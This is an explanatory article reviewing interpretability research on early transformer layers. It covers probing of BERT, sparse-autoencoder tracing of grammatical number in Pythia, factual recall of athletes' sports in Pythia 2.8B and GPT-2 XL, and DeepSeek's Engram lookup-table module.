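Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight tasks without changing BERT's weights. The tasks included identifying parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, named entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

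They measured the role of each layer in two ways. In one, the probe receives a weighted sum of all the states,

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_\ell$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_{\ell+1}$ is the output of Layer $\ell$, and the weights $s_\ell$ add up to one. The probe learns the weights along with the task, and their average position shows which layers it relies on most. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain:

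$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}(P_\ell) - \text{Score}(P_{\ell-1})$$

The average of $\ell$, weighted by these gains, estimates where in the network the probe starts to label a typical example correctly.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures placed parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network. The order was roughly the same in the 12-layer BERT-base, with each task at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large.

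A probe using only the embeddings labelled 89% of the parts of speech correctly. The average based on gains leaves out this score, so for parts of speech it describes at most the remaining 11% of words. This average is also fairly robust to the objection behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, that a probe may memorise words. Every probe in the series has about the same number of parameters and access to the embeddings, so memorisation should raise all the scores and largely cancel out in the differences between them, but this doesn't apply to the mixing weights.

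### Why the average layer can mislead

An average says little about where the work on a task begins. Imagine a task that gains 6 points from Layer 0 and nothing afterwards. Its average is 1, the index of Layer 0's output. Another task gains 10 points from Layer 0 and 5 from Layer 19, so its average is

$$\frac{10\times 1 + 5 \times 20}{15} \approx 7.3$$

By this measure, the model handles the second task much later, though Layer 0 contributed more to it than to the first.

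Tenney and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. Layer 0 was enough to label many named entities, but accuracy kept improving slowly up to the top of the network. For many of the tasks, the biggest gains came in Layers 0 to 6 of BERT-large, while the mixing weights were concentrated in Layers 8 to 19. The two measures put the tasks in the same order but place them in quite different parts of the network. The gains are more relevant to claims about early layers because they show when information first becomes available, rather than where a probe can read it most easily.

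Tenney and colleagues attribute early gains on a task about meaning to shortcuts based on shallow statistics, which don't require processing meaning. In one of their examples, "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", the probe on raw embeddings correctly linked "him" to "the hurt man". It had no information about the rest of the sentence, so its answer was a guess based on the two expressions alone.

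Ambiguous words take more layers to resolve. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-base first labelled "toronto" as a city and only later as a sports team. In a sentence about a "petro basque spill", they identified "basque" as part of a proper noun after Layer 1 and changed the label of the whole phrase after Layers 2 and 3. In another sentence, they labelled "today" as a date until Layer 3, when they labelled it as the name of a television programme. These examples show how BERT's states come to reflect the sense of a word in context, but the researchers deliberately picked ambiguous sentences, so the labels for most words will settle in earlier layers. Lad and colleagues' probe for the senses of words like "bank" was most accurate around the middle of the network, which also suggests that resolving a word's sense takes more than the first few layers.

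In the "toronto" sentence, the entity label changed to a team after Toronto had been labelled as the one being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues take this to suggest that BERT revises lower-level decisions in light of higher-level ones. But the entity and role labels come from separate probes, and the order in which they changed doesn't show that BERT used the role to determine the entity type. Both could depend on the same words in the sentence.

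### What one position has gathered after Layer 0

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed BERT-base only at the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. This is useful for testing early layers, though the researchers don't mention it. The marker is always the same token at the same position, so its input vector never varies, and a probe on that vector could do no better than chance. Anything a probe can read at the marker after Layer 0 must have come from other tokens through attention.

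They ran ten tests on whole sentences and repeated them on an untrained BERT with random weights. The untrained model's scores in this table are calculated from the differences they report.

| Test | After Layer 0 | After Layer 0, untrained | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 93.9% | 91.9% | 96.2% (Layer 2) |
| Which word from a list occurs | 24.9% | 0.1% | 69.8% (Layer 3) |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 35.9% | 29.8% | 41.3% (Layer 5) |
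| Main phrases of the sentence | 63.6% | 54.6% | 84.1% (Layer 6) |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 50.3% | 50.0% | 87.0% (Layer 8) |
| Tense | 82.2% | 63.8% | 90.0% (Layer 8) |
| Number of the subject | 77.6% | 67.4% | 88.1% (Layer 5) |
| Number of the object | 76.7% | 50.4% | 82.2% (Layer 6) |
| Noun or verb replaced at random | 49.9% | 50.0% | 65.2% (Layer 11) |
| Two clauses in the wrong order | 53.9% | 50.0% | 78.7% (Layer 8) |

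After one layer, the tense of the main clause can be predicted from the marker's state with 82.2% accuracy. This refutes the token-only version for BERT's Layer 0. It also counts against the local version, because the main verb can be anywhere in the sentence. But BERT is trained to summarise the input at this position, so an ordinary word's state may draw on much less of the sentence.

The untrained model shows how much comes from the architecture alone. With random weights, attention mixes vectors from the whole sentence, and the mixture changes with the number of tokens. That is probably why the untrained model scores 91.9% on sentence length. For tense, training adds 18.4 points after Layer 0. Small differences between the models mean little, though, because the untrained baseline isn't very stable. Its score on whether the object is singular or plural rises from 50.4% after Layer 0 to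 63.5% after Layer 1.

Jawahar and colleagues summarise their results as a hierarchy, with surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top, but their table is less tidy. They class tense and subject number as semantic, yet a probe can read both quite well from the output of Layer 0, and its accuracy on subject number peaks at Layer 5. They class the test for swapped words as syntactic, but accuracy on it is at chance at Layer 0 and doesn't peak until Layer 8. Where meaning falls in the hierarchy therefore depends on which tasks one counts as semantic.

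A better explanation of the differences is what one round of attention can deliver. "Walked" has its own token, whose embedding can mark it as past tense, so the marker only has to attend to the verb. Swapped words are another matter. If attention is roughly even, the marker receives something proportional to

$$\sum_j (e_j + p_j) = \sum_j e_j + \sum_j p_j$$

where $e_j$ and $p_j$ are the token and position vectors. When two words trade places, neither sum changes, so the swap is invisible. Real attention isn't perfectly even, which leaves a faint trace of the order. To detect the swap reliably, the words first have to register their neighbours, and the marker has to read from them in a later layer. The score of 50.3% therefore reflects the choice of position as much as the limits of Layer 0. A probe on the swapped words themselves might have found the mistake sooner.

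### Phrases and trees

Jawahar and colleagues also tested how BERT represents short phrases. They combined the states of a phrase's first and last words into one vector, grouped 3,500 of these vectors into ten clusters without using labels, and compared the clusters with the types of phrase. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement), the match was 0.38 after Layer 0 and fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 in the last six layers.

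Layer 0's score of 0.38 may come entirely from the raw embeddings, because the first word often reveals the type of phrase, as "to" does in "to demonstrate". The study doesn't report the same score for raw embeddings, so the result doesn't establish that the first layer specialises in phrases. Clustering also picks up only the largest differences between vectors. As a state gains other information, the type of phrase will affect the clusters less, even if the state still encodes it perfectly.

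A separate experiment asked whether BERT combines words according to a syntax tree. The researchers approximated a state by adding up word vectors, each tied to a vector for the word's role in the sentence:

$$\hat h = M \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ comes from BERT's input embedding of word $i$, $r_i$ is the word's role, and $M$ is a linear map. The role could be the word's place counted from the left or right, its place in the correct syntax tree, or its place in a random tree. If the correct tree gives the smallest error, the state probably reflects the sentence's syntax.

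Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes tree-like structures, because the correct tree gave the best approximation at every layer from Layer 4 onwards. After Layer 6, for example, its error was 0.0179, compared with 0.0201 for a word's place counted from the left and 0.0237 for a random tree. The correct tree had no such advantage in the first four layers. After Layer 0, the error was 0.0005 for both the correct tree and a random one, and 0.0004 for a word's place counted from the right. This experiment is part of the case for syntax in BERT, but it provides no evidence of anything distinctively syntactic in the first third of the network.

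In a contrary example, they used the attention weights of one head in Layer 1 to reconstruct the grammatical links in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The result correctly linked "keys" to "are", although "cabinet" comes between them. This is only one sentence and one head out of 144, and they supplied the root of the sentence to the method. The example shows that an early head can happen to follow a grammatical link, but not that early heads usually do.

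### Agreement when other nouns intervene

"The keys to the cabinet are" is also a good test of syntax, because the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun. An attractor is a noun, like "cabinet", that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb from BERT and, at each layer, trained a probe on the state at the blank to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. The token at the blank is always the same here too, so the probe depends on information that attention has brought in from other positions.

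| State after | No attractor | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 90.9% | 40.4% | 23.2% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Layer 3 | 94.4% | 53.0% | 33.0% | 29.1% | 30.1% |
| Layer 7 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 58.7% | 48.9% | 45.5% |
| Layer 8 | 95.5% | 73.8% | 58.0% | 50.3% | 48.9% |
| Layer 11 | 94.1% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 46.0% | 46.4% |

A probe on Layer 0 reaches 90.9% accuracy without attractors but only 20.0% with four, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The probe is relying on the wrong nouns, so its high accuracy without attractors does not show knowledge of grammar.

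This pattern looks more like a weighted count of the nouns than a copy of the nearest one. Nearer nouns seem to count somewhat more, so one attractor roughly cancels out the subject and several outweigh it. If the nearest noun were simply copied, even one attractor would have pushed accuracy close to zero, because an attractor is normally nearer to the verb than the subject is, but accuracy was 40.4%. Gibson found a similar weighted count of words in Layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Both results suggest that the first layer can collect information from other words without determining how those words are related.

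The probe may exaggerate the problem. If it was trained mostly on easy sentences, where the noun near the verb is the subject, it could have scored well without using anything else in the state. Even at the best layers, its scores are close to chance with three or four attractors, although earlier research found that BERT handles agreement surprisingly well, which suggests that the probe does miss something. Still, on sentences with one attractor, the same kind of probe gains 35 points between Layer 0 and Layer 7. Evidently, BERT largely identifies the right noun between those layers, well after attention could first have reached it.

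### From reading a state to changing it

All of these results show what information a probe can read, but later layers may never use that information. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that probing for syntax does not explain how models perform on targeted syntactic evaluations, which test whether a model can handle a specific grammatical construction.

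To show that a model uses this information, one has to change the information and see whether the model's grammar changes too. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this for grammatical number in Pythia 70M, which has only six layers. They gave it sentence openings such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park" and compared how strongly it preferred singular verbs like "is" and "does" over plural verbs like "are" and "do". They adapted three sets of sentence pairs from earlier work by Marks and colleagues and created a fourth with longer clauses.

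They searched for the relevant information with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z - b_d$$

TopK sets all but the largest values to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ measures the strength of one direction, or feature. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on the token embeddings and on the output of every attention and MLP component. This lets them see which component added a piece of information, which a probe on the residual stream can't show.

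Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders explained most of the variance in the activations, but they explained about as much in a Pythia with random weights, so a good fit is no evidence that the features mean anything. They therefore kept a feature only if its normal values differed clearly between singular and plural sentences and changing it affected the model's choice of verb.

Neither condition is sufficient alone. More features in Pythia 70M mark plural nouns than influence the verb, which is the problem with relying on probes. Turning up one feature in the Layer 4 MLP at the last word strongly promoted plural verbs. But in sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", the feature's normal value followed "dog", while the next verb has to agree with "man". Researchers who only changed activations would have assigned this feature a role it doesn't have.

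### Number is in the embedding

To measure the effect of a feature, the researchers copied its value from a singular sentence into the plural twin and calculated how far the model's preference moved:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{patched}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

They also ran the test in the other direction. $B$ combines the log ratio $\ln\big(P(\text{singular form})/P(\text{plural form})\big)$ over 367 pairs of verb forms. It gives less weight to verbs the model was unlikely to produce anyway and penalises changes that only make all verbs more or less probable. A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats the plural sentence like the singular one.

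The earliest place they found grammatical number was the token embedding, before any layer had run. The table gives the strength of the most effective embedding feature in each of three models. The first value is for making a plural sentence singular, and the second is for the reverse.

| Model | "The dogs in the park" | "The men that the dog sees" | "The man that the dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
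| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In the last column, the next verb has to agree with the noun right before it. When a plural becomes singular, the effects are strongest in this column in all three models, which makes sense because the information doesn't have to move between token positions.

These numbers help interpret the 2019 results. The embedding for "dogs" already encodes that the word is plural, so no layer has to compute this, and later layers respond to it. A probe that detects a noun's number after Layer 0 may therefore be detecting only information from the embedding. As with Pythia's bigram regularities, the input vector contains more than the token's identity.

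Pythia 70M doesn't seem to represent "plural" with a single feature. One embedding feature has some of its highest values on "men", "women" and "children". A second is strongest on objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third on words from art, religion and communication, such as "poets" and "churches". In sentences like "The men that the dog sees", the separate strengths of eight such features add up to 3.6, where 1 is a complete change from plural to singular. The features must therefore overlap heavily, and the researchers suspect that their method split some that belong together. Gemma and Llama each had one dominant feature for all three types of sentence, plus a few weaker ones.

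Almost all the features they found mark the plural. In Pythia, singular verbs are the default, and the most important effect of a plural noun is to suppress that default. This fits the first two rows of the table, where removing a plural mark works better than adding one. Llama mostly shows the opposite pattern, so the explanation may not fully apply to larger models. In Llama too, however, only one of the features marked the singular.

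### How number gets from the noun to the verb

The Layer 0 MLP then writes several features that mark plural nouns, one of which had a large effect on the rest of the network. In sentences such as "The men that the dog sees", attention in Layer 5 writes the main feature for plural verbs at the last word. When the researchers set the Layer 0 feature to its singular value at the plural noun, the verb feature moved on average 75% of the way to its own singular value.

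In Pythia, the output of this MLP can't depend on any other word, so these features are a second copy of information from the embedding, much like the effective embedding in GPT-2 small. This is some evidence that later layers rely on such a copy even in a model without tied matrices, but it concerns only one property of nouns. Changing the embedding also changes what the MLP computes, so the experiments don't show how much the later layers use the embedding itself and how much they use the MLP's output.

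After Layer 0, the computation depends on the sentence. When the noun is the last word before the verb, as in "The man that the dogs", the model can predict the verb from the noun's own hidden state without attention, partly using features in the Layer 4 MLP.

When other words separate the noun from the last word, attention carries grammatical number to the last word in two ways. In one, attention in Layer 5 moves it there directly from the noun. A single Layer 5 head accounted for 56% of the effect that the Layer 0 plural feature had on the main plural-verb feature.

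The other route goes through the word immediately after the noun, such as "that" or "in". Attention copies the noun's number to that word in Layer 2, and from there to the last word in Layer 4. In part of this route, one of the Layer 2 features suppresses a plural-verb feature in Layer 4. A plural noun suppresses that Layer 2 feature, which makes the plural verb more likely.

The relay also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the main subject is plural, Layer 4 writes its plural-verb feature at every word of the clause that follows, not just where the main verb is due. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb belongs to "minister" and should be singular, but the plural-verb feature from "lawyers" is present there too. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last word of such sentences, the model's preference for singular verbs increased.

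The experiments explain how the model transfers grammatical number better than they explain how it identifies the noun to take it from. To choose "lawyers" over "minister", the attention heads need some way to identify the subject, which is the syntactic part of the problem. The researchers looked for this mechanism with autoencoders trained on the heads' queries and keys. When they removed one feature at a time from an important head in Layer 5, 11.04% of the features cut the transfer of number by more than half. Random directions did so in 11.62% of cases, so the method had found nothing, and the researchers dropped this part of the analysis.

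### What counts as early in six layers

The part of this process in Layer 0 fits the token-only version of the claim. Layer 2 does not, because the state at "that" now depends on whether the previous word was "dog" or "dogs". Attention in Layer 2 reaches only one word back. Like the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, it puts information where a later head can use it, rather than rebuilding a word or a name. The researchers found heads carrying number over longer distances only in Layers 4 and 5.

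The absence of such transfers from Layers 0 and 1 is weaker evidence than their presence in later layers. To keep the search manageable, the researchers chose which features to test using gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change with little computation. They found that this shortcut can miss important features, and in Gemma and Llama it worked particularly badly near the input. They also ignored effects below a strength of 0.2, which would hide a transfer divided among many weak features.

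All their sentences also contained nouns whose form shows whether they are singular or plural. The form of "deer" doesn't, so an early layer would have to use information from "one" or "two" before it could mark the noun's number, much as it would need the preceding word to tell the noun in "the run" from the verb in "they run". Solinsky and Pakhomov mention that the model would need a different mechanism for "one deer", but they didn't test it.

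Whether Layer 2 is early depends on how one measures depth. It is the third layer from the bottom, but in a six-layer model it ends at the halfway point. Its relative depth matches that of Layers 11 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The BERT results favour the relative measure, because each task appeared at about the same fraction of the depth in the 12-layer model as in the 24-layer one. Busigin and Pinter's results on joining word pieces favour the absolute measure, because Pythia models with 16, 24 and 32 layers all largely joined two-piece words by Layer 3.

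These findings are compatible if joining word pieces takes a fixed number of layers, while syntactic processing spreads over more layers in deeper models. The early layers of a large model would then be more local than those of a small one. For example, Layer 2 moves grammatical number away from the noun in Pythia 70M, but in a deeper Pythia it would still be joining word pieces. For grammatical number this is a guess, because Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the full route only in Pythia 70M. In Gemma and Llama they looked for number only in the embeddings, so the layer where it first leaves the noun in those models is unknown.

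## Names and fixed phrases: factual recall in Pythia 2.8B and a lookup table for early layers

To continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", a model has to use both parts of the name. Many people share each part, and knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball gives no reason to expect that a Michael Duncan did. Early layers may therefore combine the tokens of a name and then add facts about the person. A state that encodes Jordan's sport contains much more than tokens and positions, but it may still depend only on his name.

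Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this case in the main part of *Fact Finding*, the December 2023 series that also contains the truncation test. They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could name the sport of many athletes. Each prompt gave the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", then repeated the sentence for another athlete with the sport left out. The team kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They chose this threshold to limit lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among the three sports would be right about a third of the time.

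### Finding the sport at the end of the name

The researchers used path patching to measure how much each head and MLP at the last token of the prompt directly affects the final scores. They took the replacement outputs from prompts about an athlete from another sport. A few attention heads had most of the effect, and they mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important was head 20 in Layer 16. The next five relied heavily on this head's output at the name.

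These heads write the sport directly into the scores, so the state they read at the name must already contain it. To find out how early it appears there, the researchers built a probe from the model's own weights:

$$\text{score}_s = u_s^\top\, W_O W_V\,(h - \bar h)$$

Here $h$ is the state at the last name token, $\bar h$ is its average, $W_O W_V$ comes from head 20 in Layer 16, and $u_s$ is the unembedding vector for the sport $s$. Nobody trained this probe, so it can't have memorised the athletes. When it replaced everything from Layer 16 onwards, it gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. When applied to earlier layers, its accuracy reached about 90% by Layer 6 and improved little after Layer 8.

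The sport was almost as easy to read when the model received only a start marker and the name, so the model attaches the sport to the name whether or not the preceding text is about sport. For this fact, the layers up to Layer 6 fit the local version of the claim well, although the truncation test showed that distant text affects early states in other ways.

### Two layers to join the name, five to look it up

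Attention has to bring an athlete's first name to the last name. In Pythia 2.8B, replacing the attention outputs with their averages from Layer 2 onwards did little harm, but removing attention in either Layer 0 or Layer 1 was catastrophic. The researchers conclude that attention in the first two layers collects the tokens of the name and that the MLPs in Layers 2 to 6 look up the sport. With their simplifications combined, the remaining MLPs gave the right sport for 85% of the athletes by Layer 6, and for up to 94% when later layers were included.

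For names of two tokens, the first step comes close to plain addition. The researchers fixed each head's attention at its average and removed the Layer 1 MLP, which in itself cost about four points of accuracy. The state that enters Layer 2 is then

$$x = (e_{\text{last}} + m_{\text{last}}) + V_0\, e_{\text{first}} + V_1\,(e_{\text{first}} + m_{\text{first}}) + b$$

where $e$ is a token embedding, $m$ is the output of the Layer 0 MLP for that token, $V_0$ and $V_1$ are fixed matrices from the attention heads in Layers 0 and 1, and $b$ is a constant. In Pythia, $m$ is a second embedding of the token, so each name contributes a vector that depends on that name alone.

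A linear probe cannot extract facts about particular pairs from such a sum. Whatever its direction, its scores for basketball must satisfy

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides add up the same four contributions. The probe can't give the two real players high scores without giving at least one of the mixed names a high score as well. Only a nonlinear step can separate them, and the MLPs of the next layers supply it.

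Layers 0 and 1 therefore do something close to what the common account describes, except that they also bring in the neighbouring token. However, a surname alone is sometimes enough to identify the sport, and the researchers note that even its raw embedding often contains a hint. The team also reports in its next post that the Layer 1 MLP responds more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, though the simplified model works without it. Layer 1 may therefore help recognise names in a way that this task doesn't need.

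The team calls its general explanation the multi-token embedding hypothesis. On this view, early layers produce a vector for a whole name, much as the embedding table does for a single token, and linear maps can then read off attributes such as the sport. "Early" here has to include Layer 6, which ends 22% of the way through the network. The first two layers gather the inputs to this embedding, but later layers add most of its content.

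### Five MLPs that resisted explanation

The researchers then tried to explain how the neurons in Layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup, and Google DeepMind's third post says they "mostly failed". Their first hypothesis was that single neurons detect pairs of names. A neuron can do this with

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The result is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan". Each such neuron could respond to several athletes and write everything the model has stored about them.

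Cutting the connections between the five MLPs did substantial damage, especially when the cut connection started at the Layer 2 MLP. Under the hypothesis, the MLPs would not need one another's results. The researchers also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were barely correlated, although the hypothesis predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. Only the effects on the years of his NBA draft (1984) and his Olympics (1992) were moderately correlated.

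In a third test, they measured how much more a neuron responds to a pair of names than its responses to the separate names would predict:

$$E(A,B) - E(\neg A,B) - E(A,\neg B) + E(\neg A,\neg B)$$

$A$ stands for the first name, $B$ for the last name, and $\neg$ marks a name replaced by a different one. The result is zero if the effects of the two names add up, and positive if the neuron responds more to the pair than those separate effects would predict. For the median neuron that wrote directly to the sport, only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron's own activation function. Earlier MLPs produced the rest, so the lookup takes several steps.

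Under the second hypothesis, the lookup happens in steps. The first MLPs scramble each name into a code nearly unrelated to any other name's, and later MLPs match the codes to sports. A probe for the sport should then stay at chance during the scrambling and improve abruptly afterwards. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with one larger gain between Layers 4 and 5. The MLPs do break down the names' additive structure, but only 60 to 70% of the way. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore false, though a looser form may still hold.

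One neuron in Layer 5 had a fairly clear role, separating baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.893. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron also responded to an unrelated word, "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

The failure doesn't show that these layers do anything more sophisticated than a lookup. Facts about individual athletes follow few rules, so a network that stores them may have no meaningful intermediate results for a researcher to find. There was also little data for studying some 50,000 neurons, only one fact about each of 1,500 athletes.

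Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, took the opposite approach and built MLPs that store chosen facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, went further, with a formula that sets the weights without any training. In its classic form, a Hebbian memory stores each pair of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by adding their product to one matrix:

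$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W k_j = v_j \|k_j\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j)$$

If the keys are nearly orthogonal, the last term is small and the matrix returns roughly the right value. Scrambled codes for names would help here, because people with similar names would otherwise have similar keys and the matrix would mix up their facts. Garcia and colleagues report that their MLPs store facts at the best possible rate and work inside transformers. An MLP could therefore realistically act as a lookup table, but this doesn't establish that Pythia's MLPs learned the same arrangement in training.

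### What counted as early in GPT-2 XL

Two older studies also found that models recall facts at the last token of a name, but at different depths. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced 1,000 facts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle" reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored individual states from the run without noise. At the subject's last token, restoring the state in Layer 15 helped most, raising the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

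To separate MLPs from attention, they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. At the same token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs raised it by up to 1.6. The MLP window with the largest effect was centred at Layer 17 and ran from Layer 13 to Layer 22. As *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, a value plotted at one layer in such a test describes the whole window.

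Meng and colleagues call this the "early site", in contrast to the "late site" just before the answer, but they say it lies in the middle layers. In a test more relevant to the first layers, they froze the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their noisy state, then restored clean states at that token again. Restoring a state from the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one from higher layers still did. The lowest layers therefore hold information there that later MLPs need, but not yet the fact in a form that the rest of the network can use.

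They also showed that changing the weights of a middle-layer MLP can insert a new fact. This is weak evidence about where the model normally stores facts. When they searched for the best layer, ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP worked best in Layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and a constrained version in Layer 0, both far from the layers they had identified by tracing.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give lower layers a larger role. They applied the logit lens at the last token of a subject, took the top 50 vocabulary items, and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, the items for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". The share of related words rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average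 of the subject's raw token embeddings and 19.3% for the best single token.

To find where these words come from, they set the MLP outputs to zero at the subject's last token for ten layers in a row. In early layers, this reduced the share of related words after Layer 39 by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. They conclude that early MLPs are the main source of information about the subject.

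That conclusion is reasonable for a broad band of layers, but it doesn't show that the very first ones add facts, since ten layers are a fifth of GPT-2 XL. If the window includes Layer 0, it also removes what is probably the model's effective embedding of the token. The related words would then disappear even if Layer 0 had written none of them.

In another experiment, Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers states from earlier layers at some positions and checked whether attention still produced the answer. With raw embeddings at the positions outside the subject, it did so in 5% of cases, compared with 59% when those states came from after Layer 0, so one layer was nearly enough for these words. The subject needed more processing, since using its states from early layers reduced the rate by up to half.

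The table compares the layers in the three studies. The percentages are calculated from the layer numbers.

| Study | Model | Finding | Layers | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | Attention joins the tokens of a name | 0–1 | first 6% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | MLPs make the sport readable | 2–6 | 6–22% |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Zeroing MLPs removes most related words | ten early layers | a span of 21% |
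| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Restoring MLPs recovers the fact best | 13–22 | 27–48% |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Geva and by Nanda as confirming that most of this enrichment happens in the MLPs. In Pythia 2.8B, where the evidence is most detailed, a linear probe can't readily recover the sport at the start of Layer 2. Without the layer numbers, a reader could easily mistake the paper's claim for evidence of factual recall at the very bottom of the network.

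The difference between Pythia and GPT-2 XL may partly reflect how quickly they join tokens, since Busigin and Pinter found that Pythia models join split words several layers earlier. A model that joins a name later must also look it up later. In GPT-J, which joins pieces even faster, Meng and colleagues found that attention in the first layers mattered more at the last token of the subject. They suggest that a model with fewer layers has to concentrate this work, but GPT-J's rotary position encoding is another possible reason. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) interprets this early attention as joining the name, and adds that attention at this token is not decisive in recalling the fact.

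### A lookup table for phrases

If early layers mostly look up names and phrases, a table added to the model should be able to do the same job. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built one at DeepSeek and Peking University and called it Engram. They use "Diana, Princess of Wales" to show that a model without such a table uses several layers to recognize a name. Earlier researchers had decoded the state at "Wales" layer by layer. The result was a country in the United Kingdom at the first two layers, a royal title at the fourth, and Diana only at the sixth.

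At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which reduces a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%. That still leaves nearly ten billion possible pairs, too many for a row each. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn each key $g$ into row numbers in much smaller tables:

$$z_{n,k} = \varphi_{n,k}(g_n), \qquad e_{n,k} = E_{n,k}[z_{n,k}]$$

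Here $n$ is 2 or 3, and $k$ indexes eight hash functions. Unrelated phrases may map to the same row, but they are unlikely to do so under all eight. Engram joins the retrieved vectors into one vector $e$, which depends only on the last three tokens.

A gate then decides how much of the result to use. It compares $e$ with the current residual stream $h$:

$$\alpha = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)^\top\, \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

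The module adds $\alpha W_V e$ to the stream, along with a small correction from lookups at a few earlier positions, before the layer's usual attention. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ can fall towards zero.

Cheng and colleagues tested this in models with 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For the Engram model, they reduced the number of these experts per layer from 72 to 55 to make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters, and inserted Engram in Layers 1 and 14 (2 and 15 in the paper's numbering). Both models had the same total size, computation per token and training data.

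| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (lower is better) | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% |

The model with the lookup table gained more on reasoning than on the two tests of plain factual questions, although a table of phrases should most obviously help with facts. After both models had trained further on long texts, the one with the table found several requested items in one text with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the one without it. Cheng and colleagues explain both results by saying that the table frees early layers from rebuilding phrases and frees attention from processing nearby tokens. The gains fit this explanation, but benchmark scores don't measure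 which layers have more capacity to spare.

### Do the early layers do less?

The logit lens showed that the Engram model's early states were closer to its final prediction than the baseline's were. This result needs careful interpretation, because a table indexed by the last two or three tokens can also supply a good guess at the next one. After "the Milky", a guess of "Way" would bring the lens reading closer to the output even if the layers above the table still processed the phrase as usual.

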